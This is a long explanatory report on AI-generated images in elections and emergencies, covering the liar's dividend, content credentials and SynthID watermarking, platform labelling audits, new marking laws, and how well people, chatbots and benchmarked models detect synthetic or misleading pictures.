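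This is a strong argument against the idea that AI-generated images decide national elections. That idea has now failed two fairly demanding tests, the second with capable tools and a great deal of money behind them. The argument is weaker as evidence that the images do no harm at all, because hardly anyone has measured other kinds of harm well. *Misinformation and disinformation in London* (GLA City Intelligence, 2026) calls the evidence on impacts "underdeveloped". *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which reports on a meeting of researchers held days before the midterms, still lists the technology's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions.

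### Small places and fast events

Effects that matter locally may not show up in national results. For example, if a forged notice gave 4,000 voters in one town the wrong polling hours and caused 2% of them to miss the vote, 80 votes would be lost. If all 80 people would have supported the same council candidate, the notice could reverse a result decided by 60 votes. In a state where eight million people vote, 80 votes are 0.001% of the total, too few to appear in a national assessment.

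Before the midterms, which involve hundreds of contests run by thousands of local authorities, an article in Biometric Update argued that synthetic video could keep some voters at home by making them doubt their safety, without persuading them of anything political. Its hypothetical example is a clip of armed people arguing outside a polling place, with a message that the police have closed the site. The article is a forecast and gives no example of an AI-generated image that reduced turnout.

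Timing can have the same effect as size. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, an apparently AI-generated recording seemed to capture a party leader discussing how to buy votes. Thousands of people shared it, including a former member of parliament. Slovak law required media outlets and politicians to stay silent about the election for the final 48 hours, which made it hard to spread a correction. Brookings says the recording "upended" the election but doesn't estimate how many votes it changed. Although this case involved audio, the same restriction would have applied to a picture released at that time.

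Video's advantage over text was larger for belief in an event than for attitudes. That advantage matters most in an emergency, when a false report can do damage before anyone can correct it. The Pentagon picture is one example, and the material described in the news site Hello Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* is another, though that report covers AI-made falsehoods in general and doesn't isolate the effect of pictures.

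Old footage is also available in an emergency, as sceptics can fairly reply, but a generator can produce a picture of a specific street or building within minutes. That matters more when local people are deciding whether to leave. The argument about crises is plausible and fits the experiments, but it is based on few cases, and the one with a recorded price movement is more than three years old.

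### Distrust and the liar's dividend

Another reply to the sceptics is that harm builds up across many fakes, even if no single one matters. Farid calls this "death by a thousand cuts" in the article by Nover and Waldvogel. In this view, people learn that pictures are unreliable even from fakes that fool nobody for long.

Survey evidence is consistent with this but can't establish it. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, reported by Gulf Today (2026), 48% of the British public said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions such as the government and parliament. Only 3% found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine. But the question about trust covered all political misinformation, and people are poor judges of what has changed their own attitudes.

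There is better evidence that people now reject real material. DIGIT reports that voters in recent elections mistook genuine political content for AI output. PolitiFact examined a 2024 case in which posts on X called a real photograph of Donald Trump AI-generated because he seemed to have six fingers. The Associated Press photograph showed him raising his fist after the assassination attempt in Pennsylvania. The posts relied on a copy that someone had altered to add the extra finger. Automated tools make the same mistake. Hello Rayo reports that Grok called a genuine police video of a London protest fake, in a case that drew two million views.

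These errors create the conditions for a liar's dividend, but the dividend occurs only when someone escapes blame by calling real evidence fake. Brookings cites direct evidence that such denials can work, from a survey experiment in which voters became more likely to support a politician who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation. The experiment tested the general excuse of "misinformation", though, and an audience might respond differently to a politician who claims that a particular photograph is AI-generated.

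Real cases are hard to confirm. Shortly before the first round of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, recordings appeared in which Carlos Melconian, candidate Patricia Bullrich's choice for economy minister, seemed to offer government jobs in exchange for sex. Bullrich dismissed them as fabrications that might involve AI, but Melconian never explicitly denied that they were genuine. According to Brookings, nobody has established whether they were, so it is unclear whether this was an honest defence or an example of the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake.

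Viewers face the same uncertainty whenever a politician says a picture is fake. The White House was right to call the golf-course image fake. Within about a week, Trump posted a photograph of himself with Chinese President Xi Jinping, and experts concluded that someone had altered it to replace an official with Harp, as gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026) reports. Someone who followed both stories would have little reason to trust the next denial or photograph.

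Cumulative distrust is the hardest objection for sceptics to answer, because distrust can grow even if fakes are few and none of them succeeds. It is also the hardest to test, since almost everyone has now heard that pictures can be fake, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. Warnings about AI may add to the distrust. Brookings cautions researchers that exaggerating the threat helps those who want to dismiss real evidence. People who overestimate the number of fakes will also tend to doubt genuine photographs.

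## Provenance marks and labels

When viewers can trust neither a picture nor a politician's denial of it, they need another way to find out where the file came from. Provenance systems are meant to provide one by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a watermark in its pixels. Platforms can use either signal to decide whether to show a label.

None of this settles whether a claim is true. The photograph of a flooded street that someone posts as the aftermath of a dam failure raises three separate questions:

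| Question | In the case of the flooded street | What can help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the file come from? | A phone or an image generator | Credentials and watermarks |
| Has anyone altered it since? | Someone may have changed a shop sign | Credentials, if the file still has them |
| Is the claim true? | Whether a dam failed | Residents, engineers, river gauges |

For an unaltered phone photograph of a real flood, the answers to the first two questions are reassuring, even if the caption describes a dam failure that never happened. Credentials can sometimes help with out-of-context images too, because a signed capture date from ten years before the supposed event would show that the caption is false.

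### How content credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, is the industry group behind the standard for content credentials. Its explainer and its technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A camera, editing program or image generator writes statements about the file, called assertions. These can cover the time and place of capture, later edits and any use of AI.
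2. The software computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
3. The software combines the assertions and the hash into a claim, and signs it with a private key that only the signer should have.
4. The signed package, called a manifest, usually goes inside the image file.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the signer's public key, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

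In symbols, let $x$ be the picture that the viewer receives, $h$ the hash recorded in the claim $c$, $\sigma$ the signature, $k$ the signer's public key and $T$ the list of trusted keys. The file passes if

$$H(x) = h, \qquad \text{Verify}_k(c, \sigma) = \text{true}, \qquad k \in T$$

The first condition fails if someone has altered the picture, and the second if someone has altered the record. The third is necessary because anyone can create a key and sign a false statement with it.

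A file that passes validation has an intact record from a known signer, but the record can still mislead. For example, a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing a synthetic image. The history may also have gaps. If someone crops a photograph in a program that doesn't support credentials and then opens it in one that does, the second program's signature implicitly covers the unrecorded crop.

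The bigger practical weakness is that credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot captures only the pixels on the screen, so the new file lacks the manifest. Re-encoding, such as when a platform compresses an upload, changes the data the hash was computed from, and the software may also discard the manifest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing and file format changes among the ordinary ways to lose a credential.

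Content credentials therefore reveal that a picture was altered if the old record is still attached, but not if someone has removed the record. A file stripped of its record looks like the many files that never had one. C2PA asks whether people should distrust media without credentials and answers "Maybe", explaining that it doesn't want a two-tier system in which such media are always less trusted.

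The standard has a partial remedy called a durable credential. Software can use a watermark in the picture, or a fingerprint computed from it, to find a copy of the lost manifest in online storage. This works only if the watermark or fingerprint survives.

### How a detector recognises a watermark

The most widely used watermark for AI images is probably SynthID, which Google developed and OpenAI adopted for its own images in May 2026. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and reports that Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished image, so it can mark the output of any generator. Another, the decoder, later searches for those changes.

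A toy calculation shows how a decoder can be confident about a mark that nobody can see. Suppose the encoder hides a fixed pattern of 100 bits, each a zero or a one. (The real system is more complicated and treats detecting the mark separately from reading any message in it.) The decoder extracts 100 bits from every image it checks, and in an unmarked image each bit matches the pattern only by chance, like a coin toss. The number of matches $X$ then has

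$$\text{mean} = 100 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 50, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{100 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 5$$

An image with 75 matches is $(75 - 50)/5 = 5$ standard deviations above the mean. About one in 3.5 million unmarked images would score that high.

The same calculation shows how a mark can survive damage. If compression scrambles half of a mark's 100 bits, the 50 intact bits still match, and so do about half of the scrambled ones, for a total of about 75. If compression scrambles 80 bits, the expected total is only 60. Nearly 3% of unmarked images would reach 60 by chance, so a detector that accepted 60 matches would catch more damaged fakes but also wrongly flag many genuine photographs.

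False alarms also increase with the number of images checked. With a threshold of 75 matches, a platform that checked ten billion unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about 2,800 of them. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with other methods at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which would produce ten million errors on the same photographs. That rate is reasonable for comparing methods but far too high for automatic labels on a large platform. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run far more often than encoders, and they discuss when a detector should return no verdict.

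A longer hidden pattern would make chance matches easier to rule out, but it is harder to fit into an image without visible changes. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between image quality, robustness and the amount of hidden information. In their own tests, a version of SynthID for outside partners outperformed competing methods on image quality and robustness to common changes. Determined attackers can remove watermarks. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

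Credentials and watermarks make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A credential can record a detailed history but is easily lost, while a watermark holds less information but often survives a screenshot. An image can also have one without the other. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, includes a sample result in which an image has a trusted credential but no detectable SynthID mark.

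### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

In July 2026, fact-checkers dealt with a fake photograph of US senator Mitch McConnell and a genuine one within a week. He had been largely out of sight since going to hospital in June. On 7 July, an X account posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support, covered in tubes.

According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026), the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a fake photo of Mitch McConnell on life support, even though people had shared it on Reddit and X as screenshots. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran the picture through OpenAI's verification tool, which indicated that it came from OpenAI's image generator. Google's watermark therefore helped expose a picture from a competitor's product. Payne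 also noticed distorted medical equipment and tubes that merged into each other. Such flaws will become rarer as generators improve, but a watermark doesn't depend on them.

On 12 July, Mitch McConnell's office released a photograph of the senator in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) reports that people called the photograph AI-generated or claimed that it dated from a hospital stay in 2023. Grok repeated the claim about 2023.

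OpenAI's and Google's verification tools found no mark, which was inconclusive because the same result is expected for a real photograph and for a fake from another company's generator. PolitiFact asked two digital forensics experts, Matthew Stamm and Hany Farid, whose teams found no evidence of AI generation. The best evidence for the date was the newspaper in McConnell's hand, which matched the sports page of The Washington Post for 12 July. A credential signed by the camera could have provided much the same information if it had survived publication.

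How much a missing mark reveals depends on how many fakes would have one. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a picture is synthetic before anyone checks it, and let $s$ be the share of synthetic pictures with a detectable mark. If genuine photographs never have a mark, then

$$P(\text{synthetic} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{\pi(1 - s)}{\pi(1 - s) + (1 - \pi)}$$

A missing mark never proves that a picture is real, and it is weakest as evidence when someone had a reason to avoid marks. Suppose a picture has a 50% chance of being synthetic. If 60% of synthetic pictures have a detectable mark, finding none lowers that chance to 29%. But a deceiver can choose a generator that adds no mark, and many open-weight generators add none. If only 10% of deceptive synthetic pictures have a detectable mark, finding none lowers the chance only to 47%.

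### What a positive result means

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence. Lead Stories, the fact-checking site where Payne works, has repeatedly used OpenAI's tool to check images. Its *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) traced a supposedly leaked photograph of the Israeli prime minister to OpenAI's image-generation tools. Its *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) did the same for a picture of a US airport security officer.

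The Netanyahu post appeared on 14 October and its fact-check on 20 October, while the airport picture appeared on 30 November and its fact-check on 2 December. The watermark gave the fact-checkers a firm answer once they looked, but it did not by itself slow the posts' spread. To do that, platforms would have to check files as people upload them.

A positive result also does not prove that a scene is fake. On its verification page, OpenAI says the tool checks whether its products processed a file. Someone who uses ChatGPT to brighten a genuine photograph may therefore give it the same mark as an invented scene. The origin of the mark on the picture of Trump kissing an aide became uncertain because a user claimed to have sharpened a copy with ChatGPT.

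This makes the liar's dividend possible. Someone accused on the basis of a real photograph could circulate a copy that has passed through an AI editor, then cite the watermark as proof that the photograph was fabricated. A detailed credential could prevent this confusion by recording the capture and the edit separately, as long as both records survived.

### Detectors for each company's marks

Several companies released public detectors in 2026. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed five tools. The table also includes detailed figures from a Reuters test of Meta's tool, which Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in a newsletter.

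| Tool | What it can recognise | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID detector | Marked images, audio and video from Google's tools | It missed a Google AI image when a tester photographed it on a screen |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI's credentials and SynthID marks | It doesn't accept video |
| Meta's detector | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | It missed 22 of 40 images after Reuters cropped them |
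| TikTok's detector | Credentials and watermarks from the tools of its parent company, ByteDance | It can miss files with damaged or missing marks |
| Nvidia's video detector | Statistical traces that many video generators leave | It gave EBU Spotlight mixed results and doesn't accept still images |

Reuters had cropped the Meta images to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta said its watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping could remove it. But people often crop images before reposting them, so a miss rate of 55% limits what a journalist can conclude from a negative result.

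The first four tools each recognise the output of one company or group. Someone checking an unfamiliar picture may have to try all four, and still couldn't tell whether it came from a generator that adds no marks. In the interview with Hendrix, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center pointed out that California's transparency law doesn't require one company's tool to read another's marks. Norden would like a common standard, or one tool that reads every company's marks.

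Nvidia's approach doesn't rely on any mark, so it could in principle work on videos from companies that refuse to cooperate. Gowal and colleagues consider detectors of this kind generally less reliable than watermarks. Even an accurate detector usually can't identify which generator made a file.

Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports a check of 13 large providers, done with WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. Seven of them seemed to have no dedicated public detector by August 2026, even though new laws had just taken effect. Only one of the six existing detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

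### How often platforms show a label

Most people never upload a picture to a detector, so they depend on platforms to label AI content. In autumn 2025, Indicator tested whether platforms do this by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on five of them. The platforms labelled only 169 posts (33%). Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

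In March 2026, a second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. All the platforms except Instagram had improved, but the best one still failed to label a third of the posts.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
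| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These were easy cases, since the material came from well-known companies that had promised to mark it. Someone trying to deceive people could choose a tool that doesn't add marks, so the rates for deceptive posts are probably lower.

Platforms fail to recognise some AI images partly because companies use different signals. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that Meta AI recorded AI use in an ordinary metadata field. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's content credentials but not Google's, although both companies follow the C2PA standard.

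Platforms can also remove provenance marks themselves. The AI Incident Database carries a Washington Post report of a test in which reporters uploaded an AI video with a content credential to eight major platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube added a warning, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

A label reaches a viewer only if several steps all succeed. The generator must add a mark, the mark must survive, the platform must read it and display a notice, and the viewer must see the notice. If $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ succeeds when the earlier ones have, then

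$$P(\text{viewer sees the label}) = p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5$$

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of working, the viewer would see the label about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The overall chance can't be higher than that of the weakest step, so even a near-perfect watermark does little on a platform that doesn't check for it.

When a platform has no mark to read, it may rely on the person posting to disclose the use of AI, which people who want to deceive have every reason not to do. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes an unlabelled TikTok video with a fake Trump voice berating the Cabinet over the Epstein documents. According to NewsGuard, more than 3 million people saw it within days.

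Wu and colleagues report that on 27 May 2026 YouTube began to automatically label synthetic videos that it detected and uploaders hadn't disclosed. It also made labels on realistic altered content more prominent. Both changes came after Indicator's March audit, so YouTube's rate may now be higher. Users worried that automatic labels would appear on conventionally edited videos, and Wu and colleagues recommend testing the labels' accuracy and the appeals process.

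### What labels do to belief and sharing

An accurate label can fail to correct a false claim. The notice on the fabricated Chongqing bridge-collapse video disclosed the use of AI but didn't mention that the bridge was still standing, so a viewer could have taken the video for a reconstruction of a real collapse.

Experiments with text suggest that people respond quite differently to labels about AI and labels about falsehood. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested news headlines on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

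If a label lowers belief in an accurate AI illustration as much as in a deceptive one, it makes viewers more suspicious without helping them tell true from false.

An AI label may have little effect on how persuasive an argument is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy. Some participants were told that an AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and others nothing about the author. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds. This makes sense if the arguments themselves persuaded people, since an argument's strength doesn't depend on who wrote it.

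An AI label should weaken a fake photograph more than a written argument, because a photograph offered as evidence is convincing only if a camera recorded the scene. But a labeled fake may still influence people. In Weikmann and colleagues' experiment, the deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen strengthened a false belief about her even though it was the least credible video.

Labelling only some fakes could make the others more convincing, if people assume that posts without a warning have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this with warnings on false news headlines. In the experiment on sharing, which had 1,568 participants, people who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of the false headlines. When some headlines had warnings, people were willing to share about 16% of the false headlines with a warning and about 36% of those without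 one.

Those figures can be used to estimate how much coverage a labelling system needs. If a platform labels a share $q$ of false items, average willingness to share them, in percent, is $16q + 36(1 - q)$. This is below the original 30% only if $q$ is more than about 0.3. At Instagram's 14% labelling rate in the March audit, the average would be about 33%, slightly worse than with no labels.

The estimate is rough because Pennycook and colleagues used warnings that fact-checkers disputed a headline, and an AI label doesn't mean that a claim is disputed. People may also read less into a missing label when labels are rare. Still, the calculation suggests that a platform should not introduce labels and then apply them to only a small fraction of AI content.

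When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some of the true headlines as verified, the implied truth effect disappeared, because a missing label no longer looked like approval. The equivalent for pictures would be a visible credential on genuine news photographs. Viewers would then see some files with a camera record, some with an AI mark and some of unknown origin. Cameras, newsrooms and platforms would all have to preserve the records, and the Washington Post test suggests that platforms have been bad at this.

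### Legal duties in China, California and the European Union

Companies mostly introduced these systems voluntarily, but three major jurisdictions now require some form of marking. China acted first, with rules that took effect on 1 September 2025. According to Wu and colleagues, the rules cover services that distribute synthetic content as well as those that generate it. They require explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit ones, which software can read. Labelling a false claim doesn't protect the person who posts it, and the publisher of the Chongqing video spent six days in detention.

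There is little public evidence on how well the Chinese rules work. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 enforcement campaign that removed more than 5.6 million items and penalised about 49,000 accounts, but those totals cover many kinds of illegal content and don't list AI images separately.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amending law, summarised in LegiList's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), delayed it from January. The act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must offer a free tool for checking whether their system created or altered a file. According to Compliance Week, they must also put machine-readable disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and in many cases visible ones.

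The act's first phase does not cover the part of the chain where the audits found the most failures. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), duties for large online platforms, sites that host AI systems and makers of recording devices begin only in 2027 and 2028. State authorities can seek substantial civil penalties, but members of the public can't sue under the act.

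Another bill, SB 1000, addressed Norden's complaint about incompatible marks. The bill would define provenance data as information in a format compatible with widely adopted standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It would also extend the act to all generative AI systems, not just the largest.

The European Union's transparency duties, in Article 50 of the AI Act, also began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers, which develop AI systems, must add machine-readable marks to AI output. Deployers, which use the systems, must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake or an AI-written publication on a matter of public interest.

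The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The companies behind well-known generators could therefore lawfully leave output unmarked in Europe for another four months, although many already marked it voluntarily. Companies now face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover if they don't comply. The extension came from an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

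On 20 July, the European Commission published guidelines on implementing the transparency obligations. National authorities will use the guidelines when they assess compliance. A separate, voluntary code of practice sets out technical measures, including the use of more than one kind of machine-readable mark. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the section on marking, all of which agreed to build a detector.

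WITNESS (2026), which helped draft the code, argues that the code leaves the most meaningful safeguards optional. That is a serious weakness if companies treat a single fragile mark as enough. But legally mandating one technique could lock in a watermark that soon becomes obsolete, and companies that don't sign the code are still legally required to make AI output detectable.

The European rules cover companies and professional users much better than they cover the people behind many hoaxes. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional activity, so a private person who posts an AI-generated image of a flood in a local Facebook group has no duty under Article 50 to disclose that it is synthetic. The provider's mark may be the only indication in the file, and the neighbours will learn of it only if Facebook checks for it.

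## Review by people and by AI models

When no mark or label reaches the viewer, somebody has to check the post itself. They can inspect the picture for flaws, such as a hand with six fingers or a shadow that falls the wrong way. They can also check the claim by finding out who took the picture, where and when, and whether witnesses or records confirm the event. Checking the claim can expose a real photograph with a false caption, which inspecting the picture would miss. For example, if a photograph of a flooded street is falsely captioned as the result of a dam failure, a phone call to the dam's operators can expose the error in minutes.

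Researchers have measured inspection far more often than claim-checking, probably because a test of inspection needs only images and an answer key.

### Spotting synthetic images by eye

In one of the largest tests, described in Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*, more than 50,000 people made nearly 750,000 judgments about whether images were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the real photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely between pictures, from 32% to 99% for AI-generated images and from 28% to 92% for real ones, according to *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025). Viewers can sometimes identify a generated image by an unmistakable flaw, but they rarely find anything in a real photograph that proves it is real.

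Players of an online quiz from Microsoft did worse, with 62% of their judgments correct. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgments that 12,500 people made in August 2024. The quiz had about 1,000 images, and the three that people misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of answers were correct for a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, in which the light looks unnatural and the helicopter's blades seem frozen.

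Players did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes and city scenes, which suggests that people would struggle to judge a supposed disaster photograph by eye. They also got fewer than half right when a generator had replaced one object in an otherwise real picture. Roca and colleagues think people would do even worse on pictures from newer generators.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult cases, and 165 users averaged 54%. They spent about seven seconds on each image and improved little with repeated attempts. The choice of images probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 76%, so no single figure describes human ability. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of 30 studies of text, images and voices, found that accuracy varied widely but was mostly near chance. According to *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*,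 the task gets harder as visible flaws disappear, and people don't seem to have one reliable way of looking at faces to tell synthetic ones from real ones.

Training somewhat improves people's ability to tell real images from generated ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute course and collected 2,544 judgments. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on real images. Assuming the test had equal numbers of real and generated images, accuracy on the generated ones rose by only about 4 points. The course therefore mainly made analysts less likely to call a genuine photograph fake. This is useful when people dismiss real evidence as AI-generated, but the course did much less to help analysts detect fakes.

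### Radiologists who did not expect fakes

People in these tests know that some of the images are fake, but an editor or a doctor at work usually has no such warning. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) summarises a study that tested radiologists with and without a warning. Seventeen radiologists from six countries rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that ChatGPT (GPT-4o) had made half of them. When the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven (41%) said that the set contained AI-generated images.

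The 41% is a share of radiologists, not of images, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. With only 17 participants, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 64%. Once the radiologists knew the study's purpose, they classified 75% of the images correctly, and individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. The difference between 41% and 75% doesn't measure the effect of the warning, because the 41% counts radiologists who became suspicious and the 75% counts correct answers.

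More experienced radiologists were not more accurate, although specialists in bones and muscles did better than other radiologists. Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, reports that 76% of participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays. This may partly explain the result, because people rarely look for a kind of fake they have never heard of. The study took place in 2025, and its publicity has presumably made radiologists more alert since then.

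### Checking the source, place and time

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Government Technology that looking realistic no longer shows that an image is authentic, and that people will probably judge an image by the credibility of its source. The Brennan Center's *How to Detect and Guard Against Deceptive AI-Generated Election Information* (2024) recommends established fact-checking practices.

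For the flooded street, a fact-checker would search for earlier copies of the picture, compare the buildings with street-level photographs of the town, look up the rainfall on the claimed date, and ask the person who posted it for the original file. The fact-checker would also contact residents and the dam's operator. These steps work equally well on old, edited and synthetic photographs. Some will prove less as generators look up real signs and buildings, because a synthetic picture can then match the town. Witnesses and official records should matter more, since a generator can't supply an independent resident who saw the water.

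The accuracy of professional fact-checkers is hard to measure. They publish their reasoning, so readers can examine each verdict, but there is no complete record of the claims they got wrong or never checked. Their successes therefore show that their methods can work, but not how often. In one case, they used the newspaper in Mitch McConnell's hand to date a genuine photograph. Checks before publication can fail too. For example, mainstream news media circulated the AI-generated picture of Alex Pretti's killing.

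Speed is a clearer weakness. Lead Stories published its check of the fake Netanyahu photograph six days after the post, and its check of the airport picture after two. A simple model shows what such delays cost. Suppose a post collects half of its remaining views in every period of $h$ hours. The share of views that come before a correction at time $t$ is

$$S(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/h}$$

If $h$ is six hours, a correction after three hours misses 29% of the views. A correction after one day misses 94%, and one after two days misses 99.6%. Real posts don't follow such a smooth curve, and some spread again weeks later, when an existing fact-check can be reused. A newsroom that checks a picture before publishing it avoids the problem but publishes later than its rivals.

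Crowd notes might be faster because many people can spot a problem at once. Narayanan called X's Community Notes "a big step forward" in helping users judge credibility. The notes can address a post's claims as well as its image, so they can catch the slanted images that dominated Borenstein and colleagues' collection and that an AI detector would usually not flag. That collection contains only posts that users flagged, so it can't show how many misleading posts escaped. It also doesn't measure how much of a post's audience had already seen it when a note appeared. A note becomes public only after enough other contributors support it, and that takes time even in emergencies, when a false picture can do the most damage.

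### Asking a chatbot

Someone who doesn't want to wait for a fact-check can ask a chatbot. Full Fact began testing this in February 2026. Its reporters put a neutrally worded question about a claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again after publication.

The charity identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified an AI-generated picture of a cabin window as real. It supposedly came from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger had nearly gone through the window. Models also failed to detect a synthetic view of Earth from the Artemis II mission and a fake human chain around an Iranian power plant. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and classified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

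Full Fact's list of 39 errors is more useful as a guide to the kinds of error than as a measure of how often they occur. Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked, and it often combined several models' mistakes about one claim into a single entry. Thirty-three entries date from before the fact-checks appeared, and about ten of those concern real footage that a model assigned to the wrong place, date or event. For example, Grok and two Gemini models said that a video of a Russian gas explosion showed a fire in Belfast. Chatbots therefore have trouble with claims about genuine images as well as synthetic ones.

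Some answers improved after publication. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer, and models often cited Full Fact's articles. The other six entries are errors from this second round, including continued claims that the Artemis II picture was real. A chatbot that improves by reading a fact-check can spread the correction further, but a person still has to investigate the claim first.

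OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel, which doesn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and had supplied links to posts instead of uploading the pictures. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. These are fair criticisms of the trial as a measure of consumer products. However, Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks were already online, so the retest can't show how Gemini handles a new claim. X did not respond.

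Most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's study failed to recognise even their own images. In the interview with Hendrix, Lawrence Norden says the chatbots also invented histories for AI images, attaching some to real events and crediting others to real photographers. Gemini did better in tests after 2 August, when it began to read the metadata that records AI use. It also gave more cautious answers, explaining what the metadata showed and advising users to look for other sources. This caution is useful because metadata often disappears. Because Gemini improved by reading metadata, the result doesn't suggest that it became better at judging the images themselves.

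### Benchmarks for automated checking

Benchmarks give the error rates that field trials lack, though mostly for older models. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called DeceptionDecoded from 2,000 news items. They made misleading and harmless versions of each item by changing either the caption or the picture, 12,000 in total. A subtle change might make emergency workers at a lorry fire look overwhelmed. Fourteen models, given a trustworthy article about the event for comparison, judged whether each version was misleading.

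| Model | Subtly misleading captions caught | Subtly misleading images caught | Harmless images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 53.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 51.7% | 22.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 50.3% | 18.1% |
| o4-mini | 72.4% | 46.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 21.3% | 5.4% |

Even the better models missed about half of the subtly misleading images and flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless ones. Three graduate students who checked a sample of the image versions agreed with the intended label 89.2% of the time. Their task was easier because they could see the original news item beside each new version. A person checking a real post gains the same advantage by finding the original photograph.

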